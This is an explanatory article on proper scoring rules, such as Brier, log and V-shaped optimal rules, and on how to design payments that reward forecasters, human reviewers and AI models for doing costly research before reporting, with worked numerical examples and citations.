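# Scoring rules that pay AI systems and their overseers to find the truth

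## Why a rule that rewards honesty may not reward research

A scoring rule is a formula for paying a forecaster once the outcome is known. The forecaster states a probability, say a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and the formula sets the payment based on that probability and whether it rains. Scoring rules grew out of the grading of weather forecasters in the mid-twentieth century. Statisticians and economists then built a general theory of them, and machine learning researchers now use the same formulas to train models.

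Most of that theory is about honesty, specifically which formulas make it best for forecasters to state what they really believe. But forming a belief takes work. An analyst has to read the accounts, a programmer has to run the tests, and a language model has to use computation. The designer (whoever chooses the rule and wants the information) usually sees the report but not the work behind it. A forecaster who did no work can still be honest about knowing nothing. People who train and supervise AI systems face this problem twice, because they want a model to work on a question before it answers and they want whoever checks the model to look before approving.

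### Honest reports

A scoring rule is proper if reporting one's true belief gives the highest expected payment, whatever that belief is. It is strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected payment. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) trace the idea at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952, and the term "proper" apparently to Winkler and Murphy in 1968.

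The best-known example carries the name of Glenn Brier, who proposed it for meteorologists in 1950. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score pays 1 minus the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A report of 0.7 earns 0.91 if it rains and 0.51 if it stays dry. To see why the rule is proper, suppose the forecaster believes p and reports r. The expected payment works out to

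1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals p. Reporting a number above or below p lowers the expected payment.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. A report of a 0.7 chance of rain scores about −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it does not. The score is never positive and has no lower limit. A forecaster who gives zero probability to something that then happens scores negative infinity. The log score matters in machine learning because it corresponds to the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, as *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning* (2026) notes. Unlike the log score, plain accuracy is not strictly proper. It counts only whether the favoured answer was right, so a model that is 51% sure gets the same score as one that is 99% sure.

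Properness alone is a weak requirement. Border points out in the lecture notes *Convexity and incentive design* that a constant payment is proper. A forecaster who gets the same fee whatever the report and whatever the weather has no reason to lie, but also no reason to study the weather.

### The value function

Each report fixes two payments, one for each outcome, so plotting its expected payment against the forecaster's belief gives a straight line. Under a proper rule, an honest forecaster gets the highest expected payment available at its belief, so the graph of its expected payment follows whichever line is highest at each point. This makes the graph convex, meaning that it can run straight or bend upwards but never bends down.

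*Proper scoring rules with arbitrary value functions* (Fang, Stinchcombe and Whinston, 2010) calls this graph the value function. For the Brier score it is V(p) = 1 − p + p², a shallow U-shaped curve that equals 1 when the forecaster is certain either way and 0.75 at p = 0.5. For the log score it is p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is 0 at both ends and about −0.69 in the middle.

The construction also works in reverse, so any convex curve V gives a proper scoring rule. For each report r, a straight line touches the curve at r and stays below it elsewhere. The rule pays the line's height at p = 1 if the event happens and its height at p = 0 if it does not. If V′(r) is the line's slope, these payments are V(r) + (1 − r)V′(r) and V(r) − rV′(r). Using the Brier bowl as V gives the Brier score. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore amounts to choosing a convex curve, which is why designers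 can search over such rules. John McCarthy stated the result in 1956 without proof, and Leonard Savage gave it its standard form in 1971. Border credits the full proof to Hendrickson and Buehler.

In the theorem as Gneiting and Raftery give it, a rule is proper exactly when its value function is convex and its payments are the touching lines of that curve. People often omit the second condition, but convexity alone doesn't make a rule proper. For example, a rule could pay the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. An honest forecaster with belief p then expects p² + (1 − p)², which is convex. Yet at a belief of 0.7, an honest report earns 0.58 on average and a report of 1 earns 0.70, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

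### What a look is worth

Before doing any research the forecaster holds a prior belief. The research shows it a signal, and it moves to a posterior. The forecaster cannot know beforehand which way it will move, and the possible posteriors, weighted by their chances, average out to the prior. (If they didn't, the forecaster should have moved already.)

The research gain is the average of the value function over the possible posteriors, minus its value at the prior. It is also the highest cost at which the forecaster will still do the research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (Li, Hartline and colleagues, 2020) sets out to maximise this gain, and *Optimal Scoring Rule Design* (Chen and Yu, 2021) uses the same quantity, calling it information gain. Because the value function is convex and the prior is the average of the posteriors, the gain is never negative, so under a proper rule a forecaster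 never expects to lose by taking free information. But the gain can be too small to cover the cost of research. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) starts from this problem and adds that different proper rules can offer very different gains. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the related point that proper rules all reward a true report but differ in how strongly they reward making it more precise.

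A small case shows the size of the problem. The beliefs come from a talk by Chen and Yu, *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge*; the story is only an illustration. Someone claims that a patch fixes a bug, and the claim is as likely true as false. The forecaster can run a check that gives the right verdict four times out of five, and nobody else can see whether it did. The check moves its belief from 0.5 to 0.8 or to 0.2, with equal chance. Under the Brier score the payments are these:

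| What the forecaster does | Report | Payment if the claim is true | Payment if it is false | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the check | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Checks, good news | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Checks, bad news | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.84 |

The check raises the forecaster's expected score from 0.75 to 0.84, a gain of 0.09. The forecaster therefore runs the check if it costs 0.05, but skips it and reports 0.5 if it costs 0.10.

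That report is honest, because the forecaster does believe 0.5. It has no incentive to skip the check and bluff with 0.8, which would earn only 0.66 on average. The proper rule has therefore rewarded honesty as intended, but the designer has paid 0.75 and learned nothing, since they could have written down 0.5 unaided. Looking for lies would not help, because the forecaster is reporting what it believes.

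Under the Brier score, research raises the expected score by the variance of the posterior, which measures how widely the forecaster's belief varies across the possible results. This follows from V(p) = 1 − p + p². The posteriors average to the prior, so research doesn't change the average of the linear part, 1 − p. The gain is therefore the average squared posterior minus the squared prior, which is the variance. (Li and colleagues omit the linear part and write the value function as p².) In the example, each result moves the belief by 0.3, so the gain is 0.3² = 0.09.

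Under the Brier score, the expected gain from a check is the average squared change in belief, so small changes earn disproportionately little. A check that moves belief by 0.1 either way gains 0.01, about a ninth of what a check that moves it by 0.3 would gain. Even a check that settles the question has an expected gain of only p(1 − p), where p is the prior probability. That is 0.25 from a prior of 0.5 and less than 0.01 from a prior of 0.99. A reviewer of a system that is nearly always right can therefore expect to earn almost nothing by looking for failures, although catching a rare one may be the whole reason for having a reviewer.

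### Why payments need limits

Multiplying every payment by 100 keeps the rule proper and raises the gain from research from 0.09 to 9. If the designer can scale payments freely, any research with a positive gain can be made worth doing, however much effort it takes, and it makes no sense to ask which rule is best. Li and colleagues therefore require every payment to lie between 0 and 1, and ask how much incentive a rule can provide within that range.

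The target has to be a difference in payment rather than the size of the payment. A rule that pays 0.99 plus a hundredth of the Brier score pays nearly the maximum whatever happens, but its gain in the patch example is 0.0009.

A limit can apply to every payment or only to the expected payment. Liu and Saona also keep every payment between 0 and 1. They set the upper limit to cap what the designer pays in every outcome, because a limit on the average alone would allow enormous payments in unlikely outcomes. They set the lower limit so that the forecaster never has to pay the designer. Chen and Yu bound only the honest forecaster's expected payment, largely because a bound on every payment excludes the log score. The choice of scale can reverse a comparison between rules. In the patch example, the raw log score has a gain of about 0.19, twice that of the Brier score. If both rules are rescaled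 so that the honest forecaster expects 0 at a belief of 0.5 and 1 at certainty, the Brier score has the larger gain, 0.36 to about 0.28.

McCarthy saw the research problem from the start, as he recalled in a letter to the economist Martin Shubik (McCarthy 1981). In his 1956 paper, he imagined a client who pays a weatherman, and asked how to make the weatherman both give his real probabilities and run the experiments the client would choose if facing the weatherman's costs. His solution, which shows what is lost when payments are limited, was to sell the weatherman the business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the prior odds. A better forecast is then worth as much to the weatherman as it is to the business. Fang and colleagues reach a similar idea. If the designer picks a rule whose value function matches the report's value to the designer, an expert will produce the report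 only when it is worth more than it costs.

McCarthy himself noted that the contractor may not be able to afford the business. Someone who labels data for an AI company cannot buy the company, and a rule that never charges the forecaster rules out the purchase anyway. The designer can instead make good use of a limited range of payments. A V-shaped rule, which amounts to a choice between two bets, does this better than the Brier score because it pays more for the same check within the same limits.

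### Payment and cost for models and for people

For a model in training, the payment is reward, the number that reinforcement learning adjusts the model to increase. The cost is the tokens (fragments of text) that the model produces as it reasons and the tool calls it makes, such as running a program or searching a database. The developer bears these costs in any case. They are costs in the theory's sense only if they count against the model, because the developer either subtracts a charge from the reward or sets a budget that leaves fewer tokens for other questions. A gain of 0.09 is enough to favor running the check if there is no charge, but with a charge of 0.10, the model gets a higher reward by answering 0.5 straight away.

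All this assumes that the model maximises its expected score. Whether trained models do so is an empirical question, but the assumption is a common starting point. Wu (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, adopts it as a minimal description of systems whose inner workings are opaque and keep changing, because optimisation against a training loss produced them.

A human overseer earns money or reputation for a good score and mostly spends time to get it. Suppose the full range of the Brier score, from 0 to 1, is worth $10. Then checking the patch is worth 90 cents, and a reviewer who values an hour at $30 will spend less than two minutes on it.

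People may also dislike risk, though most of the theory assumes they don't. Liu and Saona describe an analyst who believes a project will succeed with probability 0.75 and is paid 100 times the Brier score. Reporting 0.75 pays 93.75 if the project succeeds and 43.75 if it fails, for an average of 81.25, while reporting 0.5 pays 75 either way. A cautious enough analyst will report 0.5, so the Brier score is no longer proper for that analyst. Someone who reports 0.5 may therefore have done the research and hidden the result.

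Oversight of AI needs both honesty and effort, because either one is nearly useless alone. Suppose a developer asks an overseer, which may be a person or another model, whether an AI-written patch is safe to deploy. The overseer's work is wasted if it runs the tests and misreports the results. But it could also skip the tests and truthfully report its prior, which only gives the developer back the base rate and does harm if the developer mistakes it for the result of an inspection. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), raises the hope that an AI trusted to be honest could supervise other models. That would work only if the supervisor also had a reason to investigate.

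This requirement applies to several methods of oversight. In debate, two AI systems argue before a weaker judge, whose verdict determines their rewards. A reward model learns to predict evaluators' judgements, and developers use its output to train another model, so errors from careless evaluation can carry over to both models. Peer prediction, used when no true answer is available, scores a report by how it relates to reports from other people or models.

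## The bounded rule that pays most for a piece of research

In the patch example, the Brier score's research gain of 0.09 was too small to cover a check costing 0.10. The Brier score already uses the whole payment range from 0 to 1, but the designer can still change the shape of the value function. Li and colleagues look for the proper rule with the largest research gain within that range.

The forecaster in their model decides only whether to do the research. The designer doesn't know what the research costs, so a larger gain helps by covering more of the possible costs. The problem came from peer grading, where students mark each other's work and the quadratic rule had failed to make them put in enough effort.

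### Why the best value function is a V

If m is the prior, q is the posterior and V is the value function, the research gain is the average of V(q) minus V(m).

We can replace any value function that respects the payment limits with two straight lines, one joining its points at 0 and m and the other joining its points at m and 1. A convex curve never rises above a line segment joining two of its points, so the new function is at least as high as the old one at every posterior. The two functions are equal at the prior, so the gain cannot fall.

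The new rule must also stay within the payment limits. If the event happens, the best-paid report is 1, which earns V(1), and the worst-paid is 0, which earns the height at p = 1 of the tangent to the curve at 0. Straightening the curve leaves V(1) unchanged and makes the tangent at 0 slope down less steeply, which raises the lowest payment. The same argument applies in reverse if the event does not happen. The range of payments is therefore no wider than before, so the designer loses nothing by considering only V shapes with the kink at the prior.

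That leaves the two slopes, a on the left and b on the right. Let D be the average upward move in belief, with downward moves counted as zero. The posteriors average to the prior, so the average downward move is also D, and the gain is

bD − aD = (b − a)D.

Only the sharpness of the bend matters. The two lines cross at m, so they are (b − a)(1 − m) apart at p = 1 and (b − a)m apart at p = 0. Those gaps are the differences between the two bets' payments in each outcome, and neither can exceed 1. The sharpest bend the limits allow is therefore 1/max(m, 1 − m), and the largest possible gain is

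D / max(m, 1 − m).

The quality of the research matters only through D, which the designer does not control. The best rule bends the value function as sharply as possible at m, whatever the forecaster might find. So the designer needs to know the prior but nothing about the signal.

### The rule as two bets

Suppose the prior m is at most one half, so that the event is the rarer of the two outcomes. The forecaster picks one of two bets. A bet on the event pays 1 if it happens and nothing otherwise. A bet against it pays m/(1 − m) if it does not happen and nothing otherwise. At the prior each bet is worth m on average, so an uninformed forecaster has no reason to prefer either. Since D is half the average absolute change in belief, the research gain is

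E|q − m| / (2(1 − m)).

For a prior above one half, the outcomes swap roles.

At a prior of 0.5 both bets pay 1, so the rule pays for a correct verdict. In the patch example, a forecaster is right half the time without the check and 80% of the time with it, which raises the expected payment by 0.30. The check costs 0.10, so it is now worth running. The designer also pays slightly less, 0.80 on average instead of 0.84 under the Brier score. For the reviewer whose full payment range was worth $10, checking the patch is now worth $3, which covers six minutes of work at $30 an hour.

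The gap between the rules widens as the research gets weaker, because the V-shaped rule pays for the size of the change in belief and the Brier score pays for its square. These cases are worked illustrations:

| Belief before | Belief after | Gain, V-shaped rule | Gain, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 or 0.2, equally likely | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 or 0.45, equally likely | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
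| 0.1 | 0.2 or 0, equally likely | 0.056 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 (one time in 100) or 0 | 0.01 | 0.0099 |

In the first two rows, the Brier score's gain is exactly the square of the best rule's gain. Li and colleagues prove that the Brier score gains at least c² wherever the best rule gains c, so these rows show its worst case.

In the last row, where the reviewer checks a system that is nearly always right, the reviewer gains only 0.01 from the research under the best bounded rule, hardly more than under the Brier score. No proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 can offer more for that one question, so the weak incentive to look for rare failures does not come from a poor choice of scoring rule. The largest gain on any yes-or-no question is 0.5, for research that settles a question with even odds.

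### What the V-shaped rule gives up

All reports on the same side of the prior earn the same payments. A forecaster who believes 0.8 in the patch example does equally well by reporting 0.6, 0.8 or 0.99. Honesty is still a best policy, but it is no longer the only one, and the designer learns little more than which side of the prior the belief lies on. (Exaggeration is also free, which matters once the report decides what a model may do.)

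Li and colleagues point out that mixing in a little of a strictly proper rule makes the honest report the unique best one, and reduces the research gain by as little as the designer likes. But the smaller that reduction, the weaker the incentive for precision. Suppose the designer pays nine tenths of the V-shaped rule and one tenth of the Brier score. The gain in the patch example drops only from 0.30 to 0.279, but a forecaster who believes 0.8 and reports 0.6 loses only 0.004, which may not be enough to make anyone work out the right number.

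The straight arms cause a related problem. Once a forecaster leans one way, further research earns it nothing unless the result could move its belief back across the kink. The rule therefore suits a single decision about whether to investigate better than a choice of how much to learn.

The kink also has to be at the prior. If the prior in the patch example is 0.5 but the designer builds the rule for 0.6, the gain falls from 0.30 to about 0.17. The gain falls to zero if the kink is at 0.8 or above, because the forecaster would then make the same bet whatever the check showed. Li and colleagues show that misjudging the prior by ε lowers the gain by at most 3ε, and that the designer can estimate the prior from past cases, though halving the error takes four times as many cases.

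### Questions with more than two answers

Suppose a program has crashed and there are four possible causes, each with a prior of one quarter. Two bets no longer cover the possibilities. In the 2025 revision of Li and colleagues' paper, as Liu and Saona describe it, the designer lets the forecaster choose any bet whose payments lie between 0 and 1 and whose expected payment at the prior is no more than some cap. After the research, the forecaster chooses a bet that pays on the causes whose probability has risen most in proportion to the prior, up to the cap.

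Here the prior alone no longer determines the best rule, because the designer has to choose the cap and needs to know roughly how far the research can narrow down the causes. With a cap of 0.25 the forecaster can back one cause in full, and with a cap of 0.5 it can back two. If the research identifies the cause, the lower cap is better, with a gain of 0.75 rather than 0.50. If the research only narrows the causes to two, the higher cap is better, with a gain of 0.50 rather than 0.25.

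A rule can also reward research less when the forecaster reports less than the full set of probabilities. Under some rules, the forecaster reports only the expected value of a quantity, such as the number of bugs in a program. Research may teach the forecaster a great deal about that number without changing its expected value, and such a rule then pays nothing for the work. Li and colleagues construct cases with four possible values in which the best rule for the full distribution gains at least 0.25, while the best rule for the expected value gains arbitrarily close to zero.

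### One piece of work, many questions

A single piece of work often bears on many questions. Someone who reads a patch closely may learn whether it handles empty input, whether it leaks memory and whether it breaks an older feature. Scoring each answer separately and averaging the scores, the usual approach, is a poor way to reward the reading.

Suppose there are ten yes-or-no questions, each at even odds. One act of effort has a 0.1 chance of revealing the answer to each question, independently of the others. Under the V-shaped rule, a revealed answer raises that question's expected score from 0.5 to 1, so the effort raises the expected score on each question by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The expected average score over the ten questions also rises by 0.05.

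The rule can instead score only one question, which the forecaster names after doing the work. The forecaster will name a question whose answer it has found, if there is one. The chance of finding at least one answer is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, so the gain is about 0.33. This is six and a half times as much as averaging gives for the same work, within the same payment limits. Averaging does badly because, on average, nine tenths of the score depends on questions about which the forecaster learned nothing.

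The disadvantage of averaging grows with the number of questions. With n questions, each with a 1/n chance of being revealed, the gain from averaging is 1/(2n), while the gain from scoring the chosen question is always at least about 0.32. Marking one question at random is no better than averaging, because it gives the forecaster the same expected score. This is a problem for anyone who relies on spot checks, and Li and colleagues leave open how best to economise on costly marking.

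Letting the forecaster choose is exactly optimal when the possible posteriors lie symmetrically around the prior, as they do with the ten questions. In general, the best rule of this type achieves at least one eighth of the largest possible gain, even if the answers to different questions are correlated. The designer needs only the prior for each question to get this worst-case guarantee, which is the paper's 8-approximation. Li and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm for computing the exact optimum when the designer can list all the outcomes and possible posteriors.

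When the priors are lopsided, the rule rewards surprising findings. If 90% of student submissions satisfy a marking criterion, then under Li and colleagues' version of the rule for peer grading, a marker who is certain that a submission fails the criterion gains 0.5 over a marker who hasn't read it, and one who is certain that it passes gains about 0.06. Markers will therefore tend to point to an unusual fault if they have found one, which is much of what an instructor wants from a review (and presumably what a developer wants from a review of an AI-written patch). The drawback is that the rule properly rewards the answer to only one question, so the designer has little influence over the answers to the other nine.

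### Effort chosen task by task

The ten-question calculation assumes that a single act of effort covers everything. If the forecaster can work on each question separately, scoring only its best answer encourages it to stop early. The first question is worth 0.05 to it, but the tenth is worth only 0.019, because by then it probably has an answer to offer already. If each question costs 0.03 to investigate and the forecaster must decide in advance how many to take on, it will take on five. (Under averaging, each question is worth 0.005 and it will take on none.)

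*Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2022) studies this version of the problem. An instructor can assign many tasks, which differ in their value to the instructor and in the effort they take from the student. Each task has a test question with two equally likely answers. If the student works on task i, which takes effort c, the work reveals the answer with probability p and otherwise reveals nothing. The instructor wants a scoring rule that gets the student to do the most valuable set of tasks, with the total score kept between 0 and 1.

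If the instructor could watch the student work, choosing which tasks to pay for would be the knapsack problem from computer science, in which one packs the most valuable items into a bag of fixed size. The instructor would pay 1 for completing the most valuable list of tasks whose costs add up to at most 1. When effort is hidden, each task uses up more of that budget. For a single task that costs c and reveals its answer with probability p, the rule with the smallest payment range pays 2c/p for a correct answer, c/p for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. A task that costs 0.01 and reveals its answer one time in ten therefore needs a range of 0.20, twenty times its cost. Even a task that always reveals its answer needs a range of twice its cost, because a student who does no work can guess and be right half the time.

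Finding the best set of tasks is NP-hard, so a fast method that works in every case is unlikely to exist. Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of two simple rules comes within a constant factor of the optimum.

The truncated separate rule adds up the scores for each task and cuts the total off at 0 and 1. It works when the total is predictable. Suppose a student works on 1,000 tasks and has a one-in-ten chance of finding the answer to each. The student will find about 100 answers, give or take ten. A designer who sized the payments for 1,000 correct answers would waste most of the range on totals that almost never occur. By cutting off extreme totals, the designer can make each task's payment several times larger.

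The threshold rule pays the full amount if the student gets a set number of answers right, and nothing otherwise. It suits cases where the total is unpredictable, such as ten tasks that yield one answer on average. Scoring a single chosen question is this rule with a threshold of one.

The choice of rule also affects which tasks to assign. The instructor should favour tasks with a high value relative to the effort they take under the truncated separate rule, and relative to the chance that they reveal an answer under the threshold rule. The second ratio counts against informative tasks because, under a threshold, a task that is likely to succeed makes the student's other work less necessary. The constant-factor guarantee still holds if the student works through the tasks one at a time and sees each result before going on.

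### When the designer knows less

Chen and Yu observe that a conference reviewer can guess at a paper's quality from its length, its references and the grammar of its introduction. The chair wants a careful reading but may not know how much one would reveal or what the reviewer believed before starting, and these two unknowns have very different consequences.

A designer who knows the prior doesn't need to know the signal, because the same V-shaped rule is best for every possible signal. Not knowing the prior is a much bigger problem, because the designer can't tell where to put the kink. For this case, Chen and Yu assume the designer knows which combinations of prior and signal are possible, and look for the rule that maximizes the smallest gain across these combinations. If there are finitely many, a linear program finds the rule efficiently. The resulting value function is bowl-shaped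 and made of straight pieces that meet at several kinks. For some infinite families of priors, running the program on a fine grid gives a rule close to the best.

They also compared rules in a simulation. The prior could lie anywhere from 0.01 to 0.99. With probability ρ the signal matched the truth, and otherwise it was a random draw from the prior. The rules had to keep the honest forecaster's expected payment between 0 and 1. The smallest gains over all the priors were these:

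| Rule | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight pieces, computed for 50 grid steps | 0.0149 | 0.000058 |
| Log score | 0.0094 | 0.000276 |
| Brier score | 0.0024 | 0.000025 |
| V-shaped, kink at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The V-shaped rule, which gains the most near a prior of 0.5, gains nothing once the prior is far enough from the kink. The computed rule does better than the log score when the signal is strong. When the signal is weak, beliefs move so little that they often stay between two neighbouring kinks of the computed rule, so the log score does better.

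The log score pays about the same for a signal of a given quality at every prior except the most extreme. For small changes in belief, the gain is roughly half the curvature of the value function at the prior m, times the variance of the posterior. In this simulation the variance is ρ²m(1 − m), so the same quality of signal moves beliefs less when m is near 0 or 1. The log score's curvature is proportional to 1/(m(1 − m)), which cancels this effect. The Brier score has the same curvature everywhere, so its gain shrinks as m approaches 0 or 1.

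In the 2021 version of their paper, Chen and Yu use this kind of reasoning to prove theorems about forecasters who gather more and more data, so that each new piece changes their beliefs very little. The best rule depends on what the designer can assume about the signals. If the designer knows only a lower limit on the variance of the posterior, and that limit is the same at every prior, a value function is weakest where it curves least. Among smooth value functions that stay between 0 and 1, the quadratic function has the largest minimum curvature, so the quadratic rule is optimal. If the forecaster instead estimates something like the bias of a coin from repeated tosses, each toss moves an estimate near one half more than one near 0 or 1, and the log score is optimal.

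Both theorems describe a limit in which the gains shrink towards zero, and both bound only the expected payment. When every payment must be bounded, which rules out the log score, Li and colleagues show that the Brier score's worst-case gain is at least 1/32 of what any single rule could guarantee without knowing the prior. This guarantee is loose, but it suggests that the Brier score does poorly against the V-shaped rule mostly because the V-shaped rule uses knowledge of the prior.

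A designer who deals with the same forecaster many times can also find a near-optimal rule. *Provably Efficient Algorithm for Best Scoring Rule Identification* gives two procedures for this, one for a designer who wants a set level of confidence and one for a designer with a set number of rounds.

### Forecasters who dislike risk

Liu and Saona look for the rule that restores honesty in risk-averse forecasters, like the Brier-scored analyst, and gives them the strongest reason to do research. They assume exponential utility, meaning that a forecaster's attitude to a gamble does not depend on how much money it already has. They also assume that the designer knows θ, the single number that measures how strongly the forecaster dislikes risk.

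The method replaces each payment s with e^(−θs), which the forecaster wants to minimize on average. This flips the earlier geometry, so a rule is proper when its transformed payments are the touching lines of a positive concave function. The best such function is an inverted V with its peak at the prior. The payments depend on the prior and θ, but again not on how informative the research is.

A more intuitive way to build the same rule starts from a V-shaped rule for a risk-neutral forecaster. It treats each payment s as a lottery ticket that wins 1 with probability s, and pays a risk-averse forecaster the sure amount it would accept in place of that ticket. Payments of 0 and 1 don't change, because those tickets carry no risk. At even odds the V-shaped rule makes only those two payments, so it stays the same and is optimal at every degree of risk aversion.

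At other priors, rules that are equally good for a risk-neutral forecaster are no longer equally good starting points for the lottery construction. At a prior of 0.2, for example, the two-bet rule pays 1 for correctly calling the rarer outcome and 0.25 for correctly calling the more common one. Another version adds 0.75 whenever the more common outcome occurs, whatever the forecaster said. The addition doesn't depend on the report, so it doesn't change a risk-neutral forecaster's incentives. But Liu and Saona prove that, for a risk-averse forecaster, the lottery construction gives the best rule when it starts from the version with the addition, and a strictly weaker incentive when it starts from the version without it.

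Mild risk aversion can make research more valuable to a forecaster, even though research costs money and its return is uncertain. Suppose research moves a belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.25, and the rule pays 1 for predicting the outcome correctly. A risk-neutral forecaster gains 0.25 from the research. A mildly risk-averse forecaster might value an even chance of the full payment at 0.415 and a three-in-four chance at 0.678, so it gains 0.263. Its gain is larger because risk aversion makes an uninformed guess less attractive, and research reduces the risk. As risk aversion becomes extreme, the gain falls to zero, because the forecaster then cares only about the worst case, and it may still be paid nothing after the research.

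A designer who doesn't know θ needs a rule that is proper at every degree of risk aversion. Liu and Saona show that only two kinds of rule are, leaving aside special payments for reports of complete certainty. One makes payments that don't depend on the report, so it gives no reason to do research. The other pays a fixed amount if the outcome the forecaster called more likely occurs, and a smaller fixed amount if it doesn't. Its kink is at 0.5 whatever the prior is. A forecaster who starts at 0.2 and could move to 0.4 or to 0 would call the same outcome more likely either way, and so has no reason to do the research.

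## How much to learn, when to stop, and unknown costs

So far the forecaster has mostly chosen whether to do a piece of research, but forecasters usually also choose how much to do. A tester can run ten tests or a hundred, and each one improves the estimate a little, so the scoring rule has to make it worth continuing as well as starting.

Suppose a coin lands heads with an unknown probability p, and the forecaster has to predict its next flip. Beforehand it can flip the coin k times, at a cost of c per flip, and then report the share of heads. Under the Brier score, sampling error lowers its expected payment by the average squared gap between the report and p, which is p(1 − p)/k. The expected loss from error and effort together is

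p(1 − p)/k + ck,

and the number of flips that makes this smallest is

k = √(p(1 − p)/c).

For a fair coin and a cost of 0.0001 per flip, the forecaster flips 50 times. Quadrupling every payment has the same effect as cutting the cost to a quarter, so the forecaster flips 100 times, only twice as many. Accuracy improves even less, because the typical error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of flips. Here it falls from 7.1 percentage points to 5.0. Halving the error would take sixteen times the original payments.

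### Which rule buys the most precision

The forecaster doesn't know p, so it can't work out k in advance. In *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2021) let it decide after each flip whether to pay for another. The forecaster starts by treating every value of p as equally likely, so after n flips with h heads, it gives the next flip a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) of being heads. They ask which scoring rule leaves the smallest average gap between the final report and p.

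What matters is V″, the curvature of the value function. After n flips, one more raises the expected payment by roughly p(1 − p)V″(p)/(2n²). The forecaster stops when this falls below c, which happens after about

n = √(p(1 − p)V″(p)/(2c))

flips. (The Brier score has V″ = 2, which gives back the formula for k.) The typical error after n flips is √(p(1 − p)/n). Putting the stopping point into that expression and averaging over all values of p gives, up to a constant, c^(1/4) times what Neyman and colleagues call the incentivization index:

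Ind = ∫₀¹ (p(1 − p)/V″(p))^(1/4) dp.

A lower index means a more precise forecaster. As c goes to zero, the average error approaches 0.95 × Ind × c^(1/4). The theorem requires the curvature to stay above some positive level and not change too abruptly. The V-shaped rule fails the first condition because it has no curvature away from its kink. For rules that meet both conditions, Neyman and colleagues prove that planning ahead makes almost no difference when flips are cheap, and their simulations support the results at higher costs too.

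For a fair comparison, each rule is rescaled so that a forecaster who never flips the coin expects a score of 0 and one who knows p exactly expects 1 on average. The index values below are from Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. The other columns are illustrations calculated with the small-cost formulas and the same cost as in the opening example.

| Rule | Index | Average error | Flips at p = 0.5 | Flips at p = 0.1 | Flips at p = 0.01 |
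|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.279 | 4.9 points | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Log score | 0.260 | 4.6 points | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Optimal rule | 0.253 | 4.5 points | 35 | 69 | 117 |

Because of the fourth root, these small differences in error correspond to larger differences in money. A designer using the Brier score would have to raise the stakes by about a third to match the log score's precision, and by nearly half to match the optimal rule's.

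The better rules move effort from even coins to lopsided ones, where the Brier score gives little reason to keep flipping. The approximation is rough for lopsided coins. If the coin represents a system that rarely fails, a Brier-scored tester who looks only one test ahead will stop after 19 passes in a row, not the 10 that the approximation predicts. The tester will then report a failure rate of 1/21, or nearly 5%, even if the true rate is 1%.

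For beliefs x of one half or more, the optimal rule's curvature is proportional to x^(1/5)(1 − x)^(−7/5), and the curvature for beliefs below one half is the mirror image. It increases even faster than the log score's curvature as beliefs approach certainty, and like the log score, the rule has no lower limit on its payments. A designer who minds large errors much more than small ones should choose a flatter rule. The log score is close to optimal for reducing the average fourth power of the error, and the Brier score is close to optimal for about the sixteenth power. The Brier score is not the best rule for reducing squared error, even though it measures squared error.

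Osband studied this question in 1989, before the coin model, and Neyman and colleagues know of no one earlier who treated scoring rules as an incentive to seek more information. Osband's forecaster, as Liu and Saona describe it, pays a constant price for each extra unit of precision. Coin flips fit this if precision means one over the variance, because every flip then adds the same amount. A Brier-scored forecaster who buys h units at a price of c each loses 1/h + ch, which is smallest when h = 1/√c. The square root therefore comes from the constant price of precision and has little to do with coins.

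The optimal rule also depends on how the designer limits payments. Neyman and colleagues fix the average payment to a perfectly informed forecaster. Liu and Saona mention a 2026 result by Wu in which every payment must stay within limits and the forecaster chooses how precisely to measure a continuous quantity. The best rule in that setting pays the whole budget if the report is close enough to the truth, and nothing otherwise.

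### What the last bit of effort costs the designer

More precision is not always worth what the designer must pay for it. In *Incentivizing Truth Exploration and Honest Reporting*, Shao and Fang (2025) study a designer who wants to maximize the report's value minus the payment. The forecaster picks one of several effort levels and reports a single answer. Higher levels cost the forecaster more and are more likely to reveal the truth, while a failed search reveals nothing. Shao and Fang prove that the designer can do no better than a contract that pays only for correct answers, and they give an efficient way to compute the payments.

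Suppose a question has two equally likely answers. A quick search costs the forecaster 0.10 and finds the truth 60% of the time, and a thorough one costs 0.25 and finds it 90% of the time. If the search fails, the forecaster guesses. The designer can get the quick search by paying 1/3 for a correct answer, or 0.27 on average. To get the thorough search, the designer must pay 1 for a correct answer, or 0.95 on average. The thorough search raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 95%, but the designer pays 0.68 more on average for it, even though the forecaster's cost rises by only 0.15. The designer should choose the thorough search over the quick one only if a correct answer is worth more than about 4.6.

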